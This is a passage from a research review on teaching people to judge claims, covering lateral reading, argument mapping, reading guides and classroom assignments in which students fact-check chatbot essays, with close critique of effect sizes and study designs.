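Churina and colleagues also report that guided users kept more of their checking habits after ten days, although not their accuracy. They measured only the size of the change in habits, not its direction, so a large drop could count as a lasting effect. The finding is therefore too weak to justify choosing guided mode.

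The result for people who did their own searching is the most interesting and the least certain. They scored 77% on new claims, at least 16 points above every other group. But people were not randomly assigned to this group, and fewer than half came back. If those who left would have averaged about 48% on the new claims, the whole group would have done no better than the news readers.

Such a large difference between those who dropped out and those who returned seems unlikely. The published changes in accuracy imply that those who returned had scored about 76% in the first session, only slightly above the 73% for the whole group. The group also stayed ahead in the researchers' worst-case analysis.

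A harder problem is that the own-search group worked without Althea both times, while the Althea users had to adjust to losing it. The researchers didn't log what the own-search group consulted, so some may have used a chatbot in the first session or looked up the new claims in the second. Looking them up would be a good habit to have learned, but it would mean the groups took different tests. A stronger trial would assign everyone at random and record whether people searched during the follow-up.

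There are also reasons to doubt that all searching is good practice. Churina and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to search online about false claims could make them believe the claims more. In their interviews with eight people, many gave up within five minutes when checking a claim unaided. The group that did its own searching rated its follow-up session 3.5 out of 5, while every other session averaged at least 4.4.

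Tools that gather evidence also have trouble with claims that are partly true. On a standard set of real claims, Althea scored 0.68 out of 1 on supported claims and 0.80 on refuted ones, but only 0.23 where the evidence was mixed or insufficient. Three other systems did worse on that last category. In a separate comparison, Althea and four commercial tools all gave a simple true-or-false answer to two partly true claims. For claims like the one about windmills, a person still has to read the passage and decide how much of the claim to keep.

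## Teaching people to check sources on their own

In the Althea experiment, the people who did best on new claims were those who had searched for themselves, although they had not been randomly assigned to search. Some schools teach this kind of checking directly, using only an ordinary browser. The best-known method is lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. The Digital Inquiry Group's *Teaching Lateral Reading*, an outline of one such course, credits the method to professional fact-checkers, whom its developers watched at work.

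### What the lessons teach

Most people stay on a page to judge it, which teachers of lateral reading call vertical reading. According to Educating for American Democracy's *Digital Information Literacy EAD Research Brief* (2025), students and even adults often judge a website by its appearance, whether its address ends in .org or .com, or how much information it contains, all of which the site's creator controls.

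In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) published a sample lesson from their course for US high schools. The teacher first judges a charity's website by its appearance alone, and the class discusses how little this revealed about the charity. Students then look the charity up in groups, and do the same with a social media post by Joseph Mercola, a doctor who runs a popular health website.

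| | What the page shows | What other sources report |
|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation website | A .com address, a plain design, short bullet points and prominent requests for money | A respected British charity that GiveWell, an organisation that rates charities, considers highly cost-effective |
| Mercola's post | A specific fact, a link to an article, and a doctor with over 280,000 followers | He sells controversial supplements, and the US drug regulator warned him and his company about illegal claims in three different years |

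The good source looks doubtful and the bad one looks sound. Students use a worksheet to record who is behind the information, what they can learn about that person or organisation elsewhere, which sources they used to find this out, and why they trust those sources. They decide how reliable the original is only after that.

Many courses add click restraint, which means looking through the search results before choosing one to open. Another version, SIFT, has four steps: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. iCivics' *Intro to Lateral Reading* (2024) tells teachers that students are making progress when they question unfamiliar sources, open new tabs to investigate them, and consult sources they have reason to trust.

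Wineburg and colleagues first piloted six lessons with 441 students. Scores rose, but the pilot had no control group. The researchers' main conclusion was that they should teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading.

### When there is no author to look up

The worksheet's first question is hard to answer about a chatbot's reply. If a clerk asks who is behind the advice to wait an hour, the answer is an AI company, and she will learn almost nothing about blood sugar by looking up the company.

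Good evidence that a chatbot is usually right about health would help someone decide whether to use it, but not which of its answers to trust, because the evidence applies equally to all of them. Lateral reading works on websites because some sites are much more reliable than others. It cannot separate good answers from bad ones when they all come from one source.

If the answer includes a link, she can still read laterally about the linked page, and may find that the advice comes from a shop that sells glucose tablets. If it has no link, she has to start with the claim. She can search for how long to wait after treating a low reading, use lateral reading to help her choose a result from an organisation she has reason to trust, and compare that result with the draft.

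Searching the web to check a chatbot's answer can fail because the first thing on the results page may be another AI answer, which may repeat the same mistake. Someone who has learned to open a new tab may stop there, believing they have checked. Asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer, as the lawyer did in *Mata v. Avianca*, isn't an independent check either.

### What 64 studies found

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of teaching people to assess sources, with 17,120 participants. Besides lateral reading, the studies covered historical thinking, asking who wrote a document and why, and comparing several documents. Half of the courses lasted 90 minutes or less.

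The researchers express each effect as *g*, the difference between the average scores of taught and untaught people, measured in standard deviations. The overall average was 0.42. If scores follow a bell curve, the average taught person would score higher than about 66% of untaught people, compared with 50% if the course did nothing.

| | Average effect (*g*) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
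| All courses and measures | 0.42 | −0.33 to 1.17 |
| Lateral reading courses | 0.55 | −0.34 to 1.44 |
| Measures of how people search | 0.51 | −0.42 to 1.43 |
| Measures of knowledge about sources | 0.52 | −0.27 to 1.31 |
| Measures of reasoning | 0.42 | −0.36 to 1.19 |
| Measures of whether people judge credibility correctly | 0.29 | −0.28 to 0.87 |

The prediction interval is more useful than the average to a school that plans to adopt a course, because it gives the range in which the effect of a new course of this kind would probably fall. At the bottom of the range, the average taught student would do better than only 37% of untaught students, so the course would do harm. At the top, the figure would be 88%. If true effects follow a bell curve, about one course in seven would have an effect below zero, and more than one in four would fall below 0.2, which researchers conventionally call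 a small effect.

A school can't use the average to predict where in this range its own course will fall. It could find out by teaching the course to half of its classes this term and the rest next term, and testing everyone between the two terms.

The interval also covers different measures within the same study, so a course might do well on one test and badly on another. The paper is inconsistent about whether most of the variation is between studies or between measures in the same study. This matters to a school because its results would depend mainly on the choice of course in the first case and on the choice of test in the second.

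Lateral reading had the largest average effect, but the evidence that it beats the other approaches is weak. The difference was 0.18 (p = 0.093), which Fendt and colleagues count as significant because they set their threshold at 10% instead of the usual 5%. Only five of the studies took place outside schools and universities, as training in a hospital would, and their average effect was 0.31.

The researchers conclude that publication bias is unlikely. Small studies did not report noticeably larger effects than big ones, and one method of correcting for bias lowered the average effect only from 0.42 to 0.36. But another method, z-curve, gives more reason for concern. It uses the strength of the significant results to estimate what share of all the tests researchers ran would have been significant. The estimate was 16% (95% interval 6% to 32%), whereas 51% of the reported results were significant.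 Such a gap usually suggests that unfavourable results are missing, although the paper lists z-curve among the methods that found no sign of bias. Z-curve may be less dependable here because many of the results came from the same studies. Still, a school would be wise to expect an average effect below 0.42.

Fendt and colleagues name only three studies that tested people again after a delay, too few to show how long the effects last. They also call for research on whether people use the skills in everyday life. None of the 64 studies used a large language model.

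### Two large trials with little to show

The first trial, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults to groups. Some learned to read laterally about news outlets. Others learned to search for evidence about a specific claim, which is closer to what checking a chatbot's answer requires.

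Both methods slightly improved discernment, though not all of the improvements were distinguishable from zero. On average, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for the claim raised trust in trustworthy ones. Earlier research had suggested that searching online might backfire, but there was no evidence that either method did.

Two weeks later, discernment had improved in every group, and the taught groups were no longer distinguishably better than the control group. If the trial had three groups of equal size, it initially had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. Even if a third of participants had dropped out, it would have had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16. The trial would therefore almost certainly have detected a lasting effect as large as the meta-analysis average, but it could have missed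 a very small one.

*The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students* (Martini, Floris and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,288 students in northern Italy. The researchers randomly assigned classes to a control group or to one of three videos of about 20 minutes. One video demonstrated lateral reading and click restraint on a report about polar bears. Another explained cognitive biases, and the third explained five tactics that people use to mislead, such as emotive language and conspiracy theories. Students then used their phones to rate the scientific validity of three Instagram posts.

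None of the videos significantly improved accuracy. For the lateral reading video, the 95% interval converts to roughly −0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, which rules out an effect close to the meta-analysis average.

The control group's answers help explain why it was hard to improve performance on the task. These students accepted only 32% of the valid posts and 23% of the invalid ones, so their discernment was 9 points. They were already too suspicious, and the video about misleading tactics made this problem worse by lowering students' ratings of both valid and invalid posts.

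The lateral reading video did have a small indirect effect. Students who watched it were more likely to report reading laterally or using click restraint, and students who reported doing so were more accurate. But too few students did this to raise the average for the whole group. Students also chose whether to use the methods, and those who did may already have been more able or more interested. The indirect effect is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison between randomised groups. It was no longer detectable when the students took a second test one to four weeks later.

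### Why the results differ

Both trials are consistent with the meta-analysis, since an effect near zero falls well within its prediction interval. The meta-analysis also appears to include the Italian trial, so the two are not independent evidence. Schools need to know which features of a course or a test are associated with a larger effect.

**Course length** is the most obvious difference. In the US field study by Wineburg and colleagues, half of the 499 students took six 50-minute lessons, according to the education news site Edutopia. Martini and colleagues give the effect as 0.34. In the meta-analysis, each additional 100 minutes of a lateral reading course was associated with an effect about 0.10 larger. On that basis, 300 minutes of lessons should have an effect 0.28 larger than a 20-minute video, close to the actual gap of about 0.3. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because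 both trials are probably among the 14 lateral reading studies used to produce the estimate.

Length also made little difference across all the approaches. Courses of several sessions averaged 0.46, and videos and other material that people only watched or read averaged 0.37, but the difference was not significant. Practice and feedback may matter more. Fendt and colleagues report that guidance tailored to each person led to larger effects in two experiments on lateral reading, including *Sourcing against misinformation* (2023), which had 312 participants. The Italian students watched someone else search and had no chance to practise before the test.

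Differences in what researchers measure probably explain some of the gap too. In the meta-analysis, effects were significantly larger on how people search than on whether they judge credibility correctly, but the paper's discussion describes the effects on the different measures as comparable. Fendt and colleagues also criticise studies that combine the two in one score, which can give the lowest mark to a student who reaches the right conclusion without using the taught method. The US study tested skills close to those in the lessons, such as finding out that fossil fuel companies sponsored a website about climate change. The Italian trial scored only the final ratings. For someone checking AI output, the final judgement matters most, so 0.29 is a better guide than 0.42.

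**Motivation** is harder to assess because few of the studies in the meta-analysis measured it. The Italian students had little reason to try hard, and 23% failed at least one of three simple checks on whether they had paid attention to the video. Excluding them did not change the result, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Martini and colleagues also note that reading laterally may be harder on a phone than on a laptop, and that students may have known too little science to use what they found.

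Control groups can also learn something. The German control group may have improved because the first test gave people practice or made them curious, because the second test was easier, or because more careful people were more likely to come back. A group that took only the second test would help separate these explanations. In Italy, the control classes heard the same 10-minute introduction to misinformation as everyone else before the test, which may have made them more suspicious.

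This explanation doesn't fit the meta-analysis well, though. Effects were larger when the control group had lessons of some kind (0.48) than when it had none (0.31), but they should have been smaller if teaching the control group hid the benefit. Fendt and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of study differed in other ways.

### Where students go wrong

SERC's *Preparing to Support Students' Lateral Reading*, a set of training slides for teachers, breaks lateral reading into four skills: choosing good search terms, finding credible sources about the original source, understanding what those sources say, and knowing which facts make a source more or less credible. A mistake in any of these can lead students to the wrong conclusion, sometimes even after they have opened the right tabs.

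Courses can easily neglect the last part. *The Problem With Perspective* (2024) analysed discussions in two high-school government classes during lateral reading lessons, and notes that the lessons did not directly introduce the factors that affect a source's credibility. A student might therefore learn that the Against Malaria Foundation campaigns against malaria and asks for donations, and reject it as biased. Wineburg and colleagues try to prevent this in their sample lesson by treating perspective and authority as separate questions, because a source can have a strong point of view and still know its subject well.

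Judging a source's credibility does not establish whether a claim is true. *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026) examines how students reason about these two questions during lateral reading lessons. Checking both the source and the claim is especially important with AI answers, because a chatbot can attribute a false claim to a reliable organisation. A student who checks only the organisation can follow the taught steps correctly and still be misled.

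Class discussion is a chance to correct such mistakes, but it can stay too focused on the example. *Conversations After Lateral Reading*, a study of six social studies classes, distinguishes talk about the particular source from talk about skills that students can use again, and recommends in its subtitle that teachers focus on "process, not content". After the Mercola exercise, for instance, a class that discusses only his supplements may learn to distrust him without learning to ask what the next health adviser sells. The SERC slides suggest asking students where they learned a detail about a source and why they trust that place.

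### No test yet on AI answers

No published trial seems to have taught people to check sources and then tested them on AI answers. The closest is the French workshop studied by Clerc and colleagues, which taught pupils to question a chatbot but not to investigate sources.

Studies of AI tools that help with checking don't show what happens to people who learn to check for themselves. In a month-long study by Churina and colleagues, a persuasive AI discussed news stories with participants. Their accuracy improved at once, but four weeks later they were significantly less accurate without the AI, mainly at spotting fake stories. Only 67 of the 105 people recruited finished the study.

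A trial could use chatbot answers to compare the two methods from the German study. Lateral reading should help most when an answer links to a dubious website. Searching for the claim should work better when there is no link, or when a reputable page doesn't support the claim. If the trial confirmed this, a school preparing students to use chatbots would have good reason to teach them to search for the claim first and investigate sources as they find them.

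## Teaching people to take arguments apart

Source checking works on claims that someone can look up. But a chatbot also gives reasons, and all of them can be true without supporting its conclusion. Some courses teach people to find such gaps by drawing argument maps.

### Building a small map

Suppose a chatbot defends the one-hour wait in the diabetes pamphlet like this: "Patients should wait an hour after treating a low reading before they test again. Sugar takes time to reach the blood, and a test taken too soon will still read low and lead them to eat more than they need. Test strips are also expensive."

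A nurse could map this invented example using the conventions that Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, describe.

1. **Conclusion.** She puts the claim that patients should wait an hour in a box at the top.
2. **Reasons that work jointly.** The fact that sugar takes time to reach the blood is no reason to delay a test unless an early test does some harm. The two claims need each other, so she groups them under one bracket marked "because".
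3. **A separate reason.** The price of test strips would give some support even if the first reason failed, so it gets its own bracket.
4. **An unstated premise.** The first reason supports waiting, but not for an hour in particular. It also needs the claim that sugar takes about an hour to raise a reading. The chatbot never says this, so she adds it in a box with a dashed border.
5. **Objections.** These go under brackets marked "however", attached to whichever claim they count against.

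The finished map looks like this:

- **Patients should wait an hour before testing again.**
  - *Because* sugar takes time to reach the blood, **and** an early test will still read low and make patients eat too much, **and** (unstated) sugar takes about an hour to raise a reading.
    - *However*, the hospital's guideline says fifteen minutes is long enough. (This counts against the unstated premise.)
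  - *Because* test strips are expensive.
  - *However*, a patient whose sugar is still low needs more treatment soon, **and** won't know that without a test.

If the guideline is right, the first reason fails, because it needs all three of its claims to be true. The only other reason is the price of test strips, which is a poor justification for leaving a low reading unchecked for an hour.

The nurse used the map to find the wrong claim, but she still had to look up the fifteen-minute figure. Mapping is therefore most useful alongside source checking. It also takes more work than answering the assumption questions in some AI tools, which suggest premises to choose from.

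In prose, a writer can join two sentences with "also" without deciding how they are related. Mapping software makes the user attach each claim to another one, as a reason or an objection, and decide whether it works alone. The software doesn't check whether these decisions are correct. It would have accepted the nurse's map even if she had put the test strips in the first bracket, so learners need someone to look at their maps.

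The labels on the boxes also affect what people write. *The Impacts of Domain-General vs. Domain-Specific Diagramming Tools on Writing* (Barstow, Fazio and colleagues, 2016) compared three semesters of a university course in psychology research methods. Students in the first semester wrote the introduction to a research paper without a diagram. Those in the second drew a diagram of hypotheses, claims and citations before writing, and those in the third used one with boxes designed for psychology. Both diagram groups cited more relevant studies and more studies that opposed their hypothesis. The third group also wrote more than the others about whether the studies they cited were scientifically sound.

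The researchers did not assign students at random, although the three groups had similar grades and admission test scores. They also designed the third diagram after seeing where the first two groups did badly. Still, the results suggest that a tool for checking AI answers should have a box for whatever its users tend to leave out, such as whether a source supports the claim as worded.

### A semester of mapping at Princeton

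The best-known evidence that mapping builds a lasting skill comes from a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton. Cullen and colleagues ran it seven times between 2013 and 2017, with 105 students in total. Each week, students worked in twos and threes to map arguments from philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. They then mapped new texts on their own and received comments on their drafts and again on their revisions. The instructors rarely explained what a text meant, so students had to work it out.

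The control group was 56 other first-year students. The researchers focused on recruiting students who had wanted to join the seminar but found it full, which made the two groups more alike than if they had recruited uninterested students. They could not assign seminar places at random.

All the students took a logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, at the start and end of the semester. In this section, students read short arguments and answer questions about them, such as what an argument assumes. Half took one version first and half took the other first, so a difference in difficulty between the versions could not have produced the gain.

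| | Seminar | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers at the start | 15.9 | 17.4 |
| Average gain | 2.6 | 0.5 |

The published effect is *d* = 0.71 (95% interval 0.37 to 1.04), where *d*, like *g* in the previous section, is a difference in standard deviations. This figure probably overstates the seminar's effect, for two reasons.

First, the seminar students started lower, and students with low first scores tended to gain more in both groups. When the researchers adjusted for this, the seminar's advantage fell from 2.1 questions to 1.5 (0.67 to 2.34). They describe the initial difference as unreliable (p = 0.15), but the published averages and spread imply a p-value of about 0.03. Either the groups did differ at the start or one of the figures is wrong.

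The second reason is the choice of standard deviation. The 0.71 comes from dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of students' *gains*, about 3 questions. When comparing courses, it is more usual to divide by the standard deviation of their *scores*, which was 4.1 questions. With the adjusted advantage of 1.5 questions, that gives 1.5 ÷ 4.1, or about 0.37, close to the average of 0.42 for courses in checking sources. That is still a worthwhile gain on a demanding test that the seminar did not use for practice.

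Cullen and colleagues also compared essays by the 15 students in one of the seminars with 44 essays from a large introductory philosophy course. Both groups wrote on the same topics after the same readings, and the marker did not know who had written which essay or what the study was testing. The seminar essays scored higher on structure, accuracy and understanding, with a combined effect of 0.87 (interval 0.26 to 1.48), so the true difference could be modest or very large. The comparison students came from a different course and had not necessarily wanted a place in the seminar.

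Even if the seminar caused all of these gains, they may have come from something other than the diagrams. Students reported spending 5.5 hours a week on the problem sets, and a typical class lasted three hours, which comes to about 100 hours over the semester. Three instructors circulated among 15 students. The control group had no training in analysing arguments. A course with the same texts, hours and feedback, but with written outlines instead of diagrams, might have produced gains as large.

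*The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* reports a trial that compared maps with outlines. Over eight weeks, 81 psychology students learned mapping, learned to write hierarchical outlines, or had no training. Compared with the untrained group, the mapping group scored higher on evaluation and inductive reasoning, and the outlining group scored higher on analysis and inductive reasoning. Both methods therefore seem to teach some critical thinking skills. But with about 27 students per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference between maps and outlines only if it was at least about 0.76 standard deviations. A school that can't afford mapping software has no strong reason to think outlines would work less well.

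### When two tests disagree

Many earlier studies of mapping reported large gains on another test, the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of research on argument visualisation, mentions one that found a 20% improvement. But Cullen and colleagues point to studies in which the same students took both tests, and the effects on the LSAT questions were a third as large.

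Nobody has established why, but the California test has known weaknesses. Its questions don't measure a single skill very consistently, and its two versions are not equally difficult. Some questions also appear in both versions, unchanged or with trivial changes, so students who take one version before a course and the other after it may remember some of the answers. In her doctoral thesis, *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, van der Brugge (2018) concludes that most critical thinking tests fall short of the usual standards for tests. Where one does measure something reliably, it is unclear how far this differs from intelligence or careful reading. She also co-wrote the Princeton study, so her judgement is not independent of it.

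A small trial of a course could find a large improvement in "critical thinking" with one test and no improvement with another. Suppose a course raises scores by 0.6 standard deviations on the California test and 0.2 on the LSAT questions. A trial with 44 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the first effect, but the same chance of detecting the second would require about 390 per group.

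A provider who claims general improvement should therefore show gains on at least two tests that the course did not prepare students for. The Princeton result is more convincing than larger gains on the California test because it came from a test that is harder to improve on. But even the LSAT questions resemble what the seminar taught, since both involve finding the structure of a short written argument. Students don't have to judge whether the premises are true, so someone could answer every question correctly and still accept an AI answer whose reasoning is valid but starts from an invented fact.

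### A reading guide for false claims

Mapping takes months to teach. In *Fighting "bad science" in the information age*, Tseng, Bonilla and MacPherson (2021) tested a critical reading guide, which is much shorter and is one of the closest classroom equivalents to forced critique. They randomly assigned 1,081 students within 43 science classes at Californian high schools to either complete the guide or summarise the same article.

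The article made flawed claims about dog vaccines, including that the disease distemper is so rare that dogs don't need to be vaccinated against it. The guide's questions covered the author's evidence, what was missing, what else might explain the author's view and how the author might be wrong. One student suggested that distemper might be rare because the vaccine had worked. Everyone then read a second flawed article without the guide and rated how credible its author, source and arguments were. The researchers call wariness on these ratings "epistemic vigilance".

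| Students counted | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned who finished the last survey | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.26 |
| The same students, allowing for background and first scores | 0.08 | −0.04 to 0.20 |
| Those who did the activity, as published | 0.32 | 0.03 to 0.60 |

The first two rows show what happens when teachers hand out the guide, which is what a school would want to know. There is no clear effect. The third row is an attempt to estimate the guide's effect on students who use it, and the "moderate effect" reported in the abstract is based on this figure.

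The estimate of 0.32 is doubtful. The standard method divides the effect of being assigned the guide by the share of students who used it because of the assignment. About three-quarters of the students given the guide completed at least the beginning of it, and 0.077 ÷ 0.75 is about 0.10. The paper's discussion also gives the effect as 0.10, but it says this would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th, when an effect of that size would move a student only to the 54th.

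The larger figure may come from how the researchers calculated it. They describe using completion of the start of the activity to isolate the guide's effect, whereas researchers normally use the random assignment for this. Students who complete an exercise may already be more careful readers, so the figure could include differences that existed before they used the guide.

Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Among students with the guide, 30.0% did not finish the last survey, compared with 20.8% of the others. Students with the guide were also about 32 percentage points less likely to finish the written questions in their activity. The researchers suspect that the guide was too long and that slow school internet connections may have made the problem worse.

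Even a clear effect would have been hard to interpret, because both articles were flawed and a student who distrusted everything would have scored highest. A repeat of this trial should include a sound article.

### From soft drinks to a dispute at home

In *Developing argumentation skills for democratic citizenship*, Iordanou, Fotiou and Zembylas (2026) taught 112 sixth graders in Cyprus to argue with one another. Four classes discussed undocumented immigrants in the United States, and the other three discussed whether healthy people should drink soft drinks. Pupils worked in pairs that shared a view and debated opposing pairs by text message, using cards with facts that supported both sides. They reviewed their own replies, prepared for a final debate between the two sides and received an argument map of it as feedback. Pupils earned points for using evidence and answering the other side,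 whichever position they took.

The researchers tested whether these skills would carry over to a subject that mattered more to the pupils. Before and after the course, everyone wrote about whether Turkish settlers in northern Cyprus should stay in houses that had belonged to Greek Cypriots. About 90% of the pupils were Greek Cypriots. The share of essays that mentioned both positions rose from 19.6% to 58.0%. Pupils who had practised on soft drinks improved about as much as those who had practised on immigration.

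Part of this rise reflects longer essays. Pupils made about five distinct points in the final essay, twice as many as before, which gave them more chances to mention the other side. In a statistical model that seems to adjust for length, the rise was only 17 percentage points, with an interval from 0 to 33. The evidence is firmer that pupils changed the kinds of points they made. The share of points that attacked the opposing position doubled from 9% to 18%, while the share that simply supported their own position fell from 69% to 50%.

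It is less certain that the skill came from the earlier topic. Before the final essay, all the pupils spent a session debating the settlers' houses, using four new fact cards. One card said that moving the settlers might be unfair because Turkey had promised them the houses, and that argument appeared 20 times in the final essays. Pupils may therefore have learned the opposing arguments on this topic without learning to look for them on others.

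Every class took the course. Iordanou and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a group with no chance to argue about the houses to distinguish skill from familiarity with the topic. Adding classes that had only the one session on the houses would also show what the earlier practice contributed. Without that comparison, the study's evidence of transfer is encouraging but incomplete. The study also measured whether pupils considered two sides, but an essay can consider both and still reach a badly supported conclusion.

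### The state of the evidence

These problems are common in research on mapping. *Charting the field* found 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments, which usually means the researchers compared existing groups, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The studies measured success in so many ways, from standard tests to course grades, that the review did not combine their results. It calls for large randomised trials and for research on whether the benefits last.

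The review also found that 18 studies trained students to use the software, while only 11 taught them how arguments work. The other 16 offered no training or didn't mention any. This is a poor basis for judging mapping, because beginners often struggle to organise and link claims, and may still struggle after learning to use the software.

The researchers searched for studies in February 2024, so they will have missed most work on chatbots. More recent projects mostly use AI to draw argument maps or to help people write. No published trial seems to have taught people to map arguments and then measured how well they judge AI-written ones.

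*Critical Inker* (2026) describes a prototype that extracts the structure of a writer's argument, then either displays it or asks questions about its weak links. Its maps overlapped 91.2% with those of human annotators. It was 87% accurate at judging whether an argument was valid, so it would misjudge about one in eight, and a user would need some skill to notice. In early feedback, users found the display clear but "complex". The questions made some people think for themselves, though others felt they had already addressed the point.

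Students may well use such features when they have them. *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026) reports that students in real classes often rearranged their claims, evidence and counterarguments on screen and rated this as helpful. This is evidence that students will do the work, which the Californian reading guide did not always get them to do, but it does not show that their arguments improved.

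A map of the AI's own reasoning is closer to what the nurse needs. *Graphionale* (2026) examines how such maps affect people's decisions. For its preliminary study, the researchers told an AI to turn text into a map with arrows that show only support, "never opposition", and let it leave out unstated premises. A map made this way would show the nurse the chatbot's case for waiting an hour, with no objections and possibly without the false premise. It could make a bad argument look better organised than it did in prose.

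People can also practise on AI arguments without a diagram. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), 36 master's students at a Swedish university each chose an argument written by a chatbot, wrote a counterargument and reviewed two by other students. The study assesses the logic of what they wrote. That is a reasonable way to mark an exercise in arguing, but a student can argue well against a chatbot that is right. To learn when to accept an answer, students also need to practise on sound arguments and find out afterwards which arguments were sound and which were flawed.

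## Assignments in which students check AI output

Teachers who want students to practise on AI writing often choose a simpler exercise than argument mapping. Students ask a chatbot for an essay or a solution and then mark it. The exercise combines forced critique with forced citation and needs no special software.

### How the assignment works

*Benefits of Critiquing a ChatGPT Generated Essay* (Long, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example from a supply chain course at the University of Florida. The topic was ABC analysis, which sorts stock into three classes so that managers can concentrate on the most important items.

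1. **Generate.** Each student asked ChatGPT for an essay of 160 to 180 words with references, and could try several prompts.
2. **Check each sentence.** Students used their lecture notes to decide whether it was correct. A partly correct sentence did not pass.
3. **Test the references.** Students checked whether each one existed and was relevant.
4. **Correct.** They rewrote every sentence that they could not verify.
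5. **Defend.** They handed in their sentence-by-sentence notes.

*The ChatGPT Fact-Check* (Holzmann, Anand and Payumo, 2025) is an assignment for college science courses. Students have to judge ChatGPT's claims by the experimental evidence in primary sources, the papers in which scientists report their own results.

One Florida student's essay cited a 2012 study by Pareek and Sirohi in support of ABC analysis. The student found that the study did not exist, but still wrote that the claim was true and gave no other source. The claim-checking procedure described earlier would have required the student to find a real source or drop the claim.

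Other faults were harder to see. Many of the essays called class A items "high-value" without explaining that an item's class depends on its unit cost multiplied by the number used in a year. Suppose a factory uses 100,000 bolts a year at 10 cents each and two engines at $2,000 each. It spends $10,000 on bolts and $4,000 on engines, so the cheap bolts may belong in the higher class. A beginner could easily read "high-value" as "expensive" and mark the sentence correct.

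All the essays also left out a step the course had taught, which is to check the finished classes for misplaced items. Students who check one sentence at a time won't notice a missing step, so the instructions should also include a question about what the essay leaves out.

### Errors, error rates and feedback

A teacher must choose between using the chatbot's own errors and planting some. The chatbot's own errors are realistic, but every student gets a different essay. With 38 students and eight or nine sentences per essay, the Florida instructor had more than 300 sentences to assess. A good model may also make too few errors for the exercise to work. If 2% of its sentences are wrong, a nine-sentence essay has an 83% chance of containing no errors, and only about five students in a class of 30 would have anything to find.

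Long and colleagues suggest that the instructor prepare one essay for the whole class and add or remove faults. The instructor then has an answer key, and every student faces the same difficulty. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment on AI writing suggestions, shows how to balance sound and flawed material. Each student received eight suggestions about their own proposal, four sound and four flawed, on corresponding aspects of the work. With equal numbers of each, a student who rejects everything does no better than one who accepts everything. One of the flawed suggestions relied on fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references.

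The teacher must also decide what to tell students about the number of errors. Telling them to find errors implies that there are some. One Florida student "felt incentivized to try and prove ChatGPT wrong", which encourages effort but could lead students to mark correct sentences as wrong. If students know the exact number, they can stop looking once they reach it. A teacher could instead say that some essays contain no errors, and take marks off for bad corrections as well as for missed errors.

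Feedback matters because students can finish the exercise without knowing what they missed. The student who found the invented study changed two of nine sentences. The instructor changed eight and judged one of the student's corrections wrong. Yet the student later wrote that the essay had "complemented what I had already learned". The comparison is harsh because the instructor corrected imprecise wording as well as errors, and no second marker checked the changes. But a student who accepts a misleading sentence and gets no feedback on it may remember it as fact.

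### What the classroom studies measured

The published studies offer teachers good ideas, but little evidence that these assignments improve judgement. Holzmann and colleagues' abstract gives the assignment's aims but no results. Oates and Johnson studied biomedical master's students at Leeds Beckett University (*ChatGPT in the Classroom*, 2025). Lamberti, Lawrence and colleagues worked with introductory data science courses at George Mason University (*Pilot Study on Generative AI and Critical Thinking in Higher Education Classrooms*, 2025).

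| Study | Students | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oates and Johnson | 10 volunteers | The students' own average marks | Marks for the work; opinions |
| Lamberti and colleagues | 21, of whom 10 entered the main analysis | Students who did the same assignment without a video lesson | Marks for the work |
| Long and colleagues | 31 | None | Opinions; errors found, for 11 students |

The Leeds Beckett students had four weeks to generate an essay with ChatGPT on how COVID-19 had affected biomedical science and to criticise it using peer-reviewed papers. Their marks for the ChatGPT essays were close to their usual marks, and their marks for the critiques were higher. Oates and Johnson conclude that ChatGPT works better as something to criticise than as a way of writing essays. However, they marked the work themselves, with a rubric the students had already seen, and they compared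 marks for different kinds of task. They did not test the students' critical skills before and after, so the higher marks don't show that anyone improved.

At George Mason University, every student had to criticise AI output, but only some first watched a 15-minute video about it. Even a clear result would therefore have been evidence about the effect of the video, not the assignment. The analysis compared six students from one summer session with four from a later one. The difference in scores was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but not after the researchers removed students who had scored zero for not submitting the work. The researchers call the evidence weak.

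In Florida, 23 of the 30 students who answered a survey said the assignment had helped them understand the topic, and the other seven had mixed views. The researchers also counted 19 answers that described critical thinking, such as looking up a doubtful statement. But the survey question was about ABC analysis, so some students may have thought critically without mentioning it. The answers also don't show how well students thought critically.

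*LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025) has a better design for measuring skill, although the participants criticised research papers instead of AI output. External reviewers scored their critical thinking before and after two weeks of training. Two groups that exchanged thoughts with an AI as they read improved by more than one standard deviation, while a third group without the exchanges did not improve significantly. The published statistical tests imply about 15 people per group, so the true gains, and any advantage over the third group, could be much smaller.

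### ChatGPT and reasoning lessons at Bocconi

A much larger experiment tested whether students benefit from lessons in reasoning when they also have a chatbot. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan to four groups.

| | No ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| **No reasoning lesson** | 249 students | 197 students |
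| **Reasoning lesson** | 256 students | 351 students |

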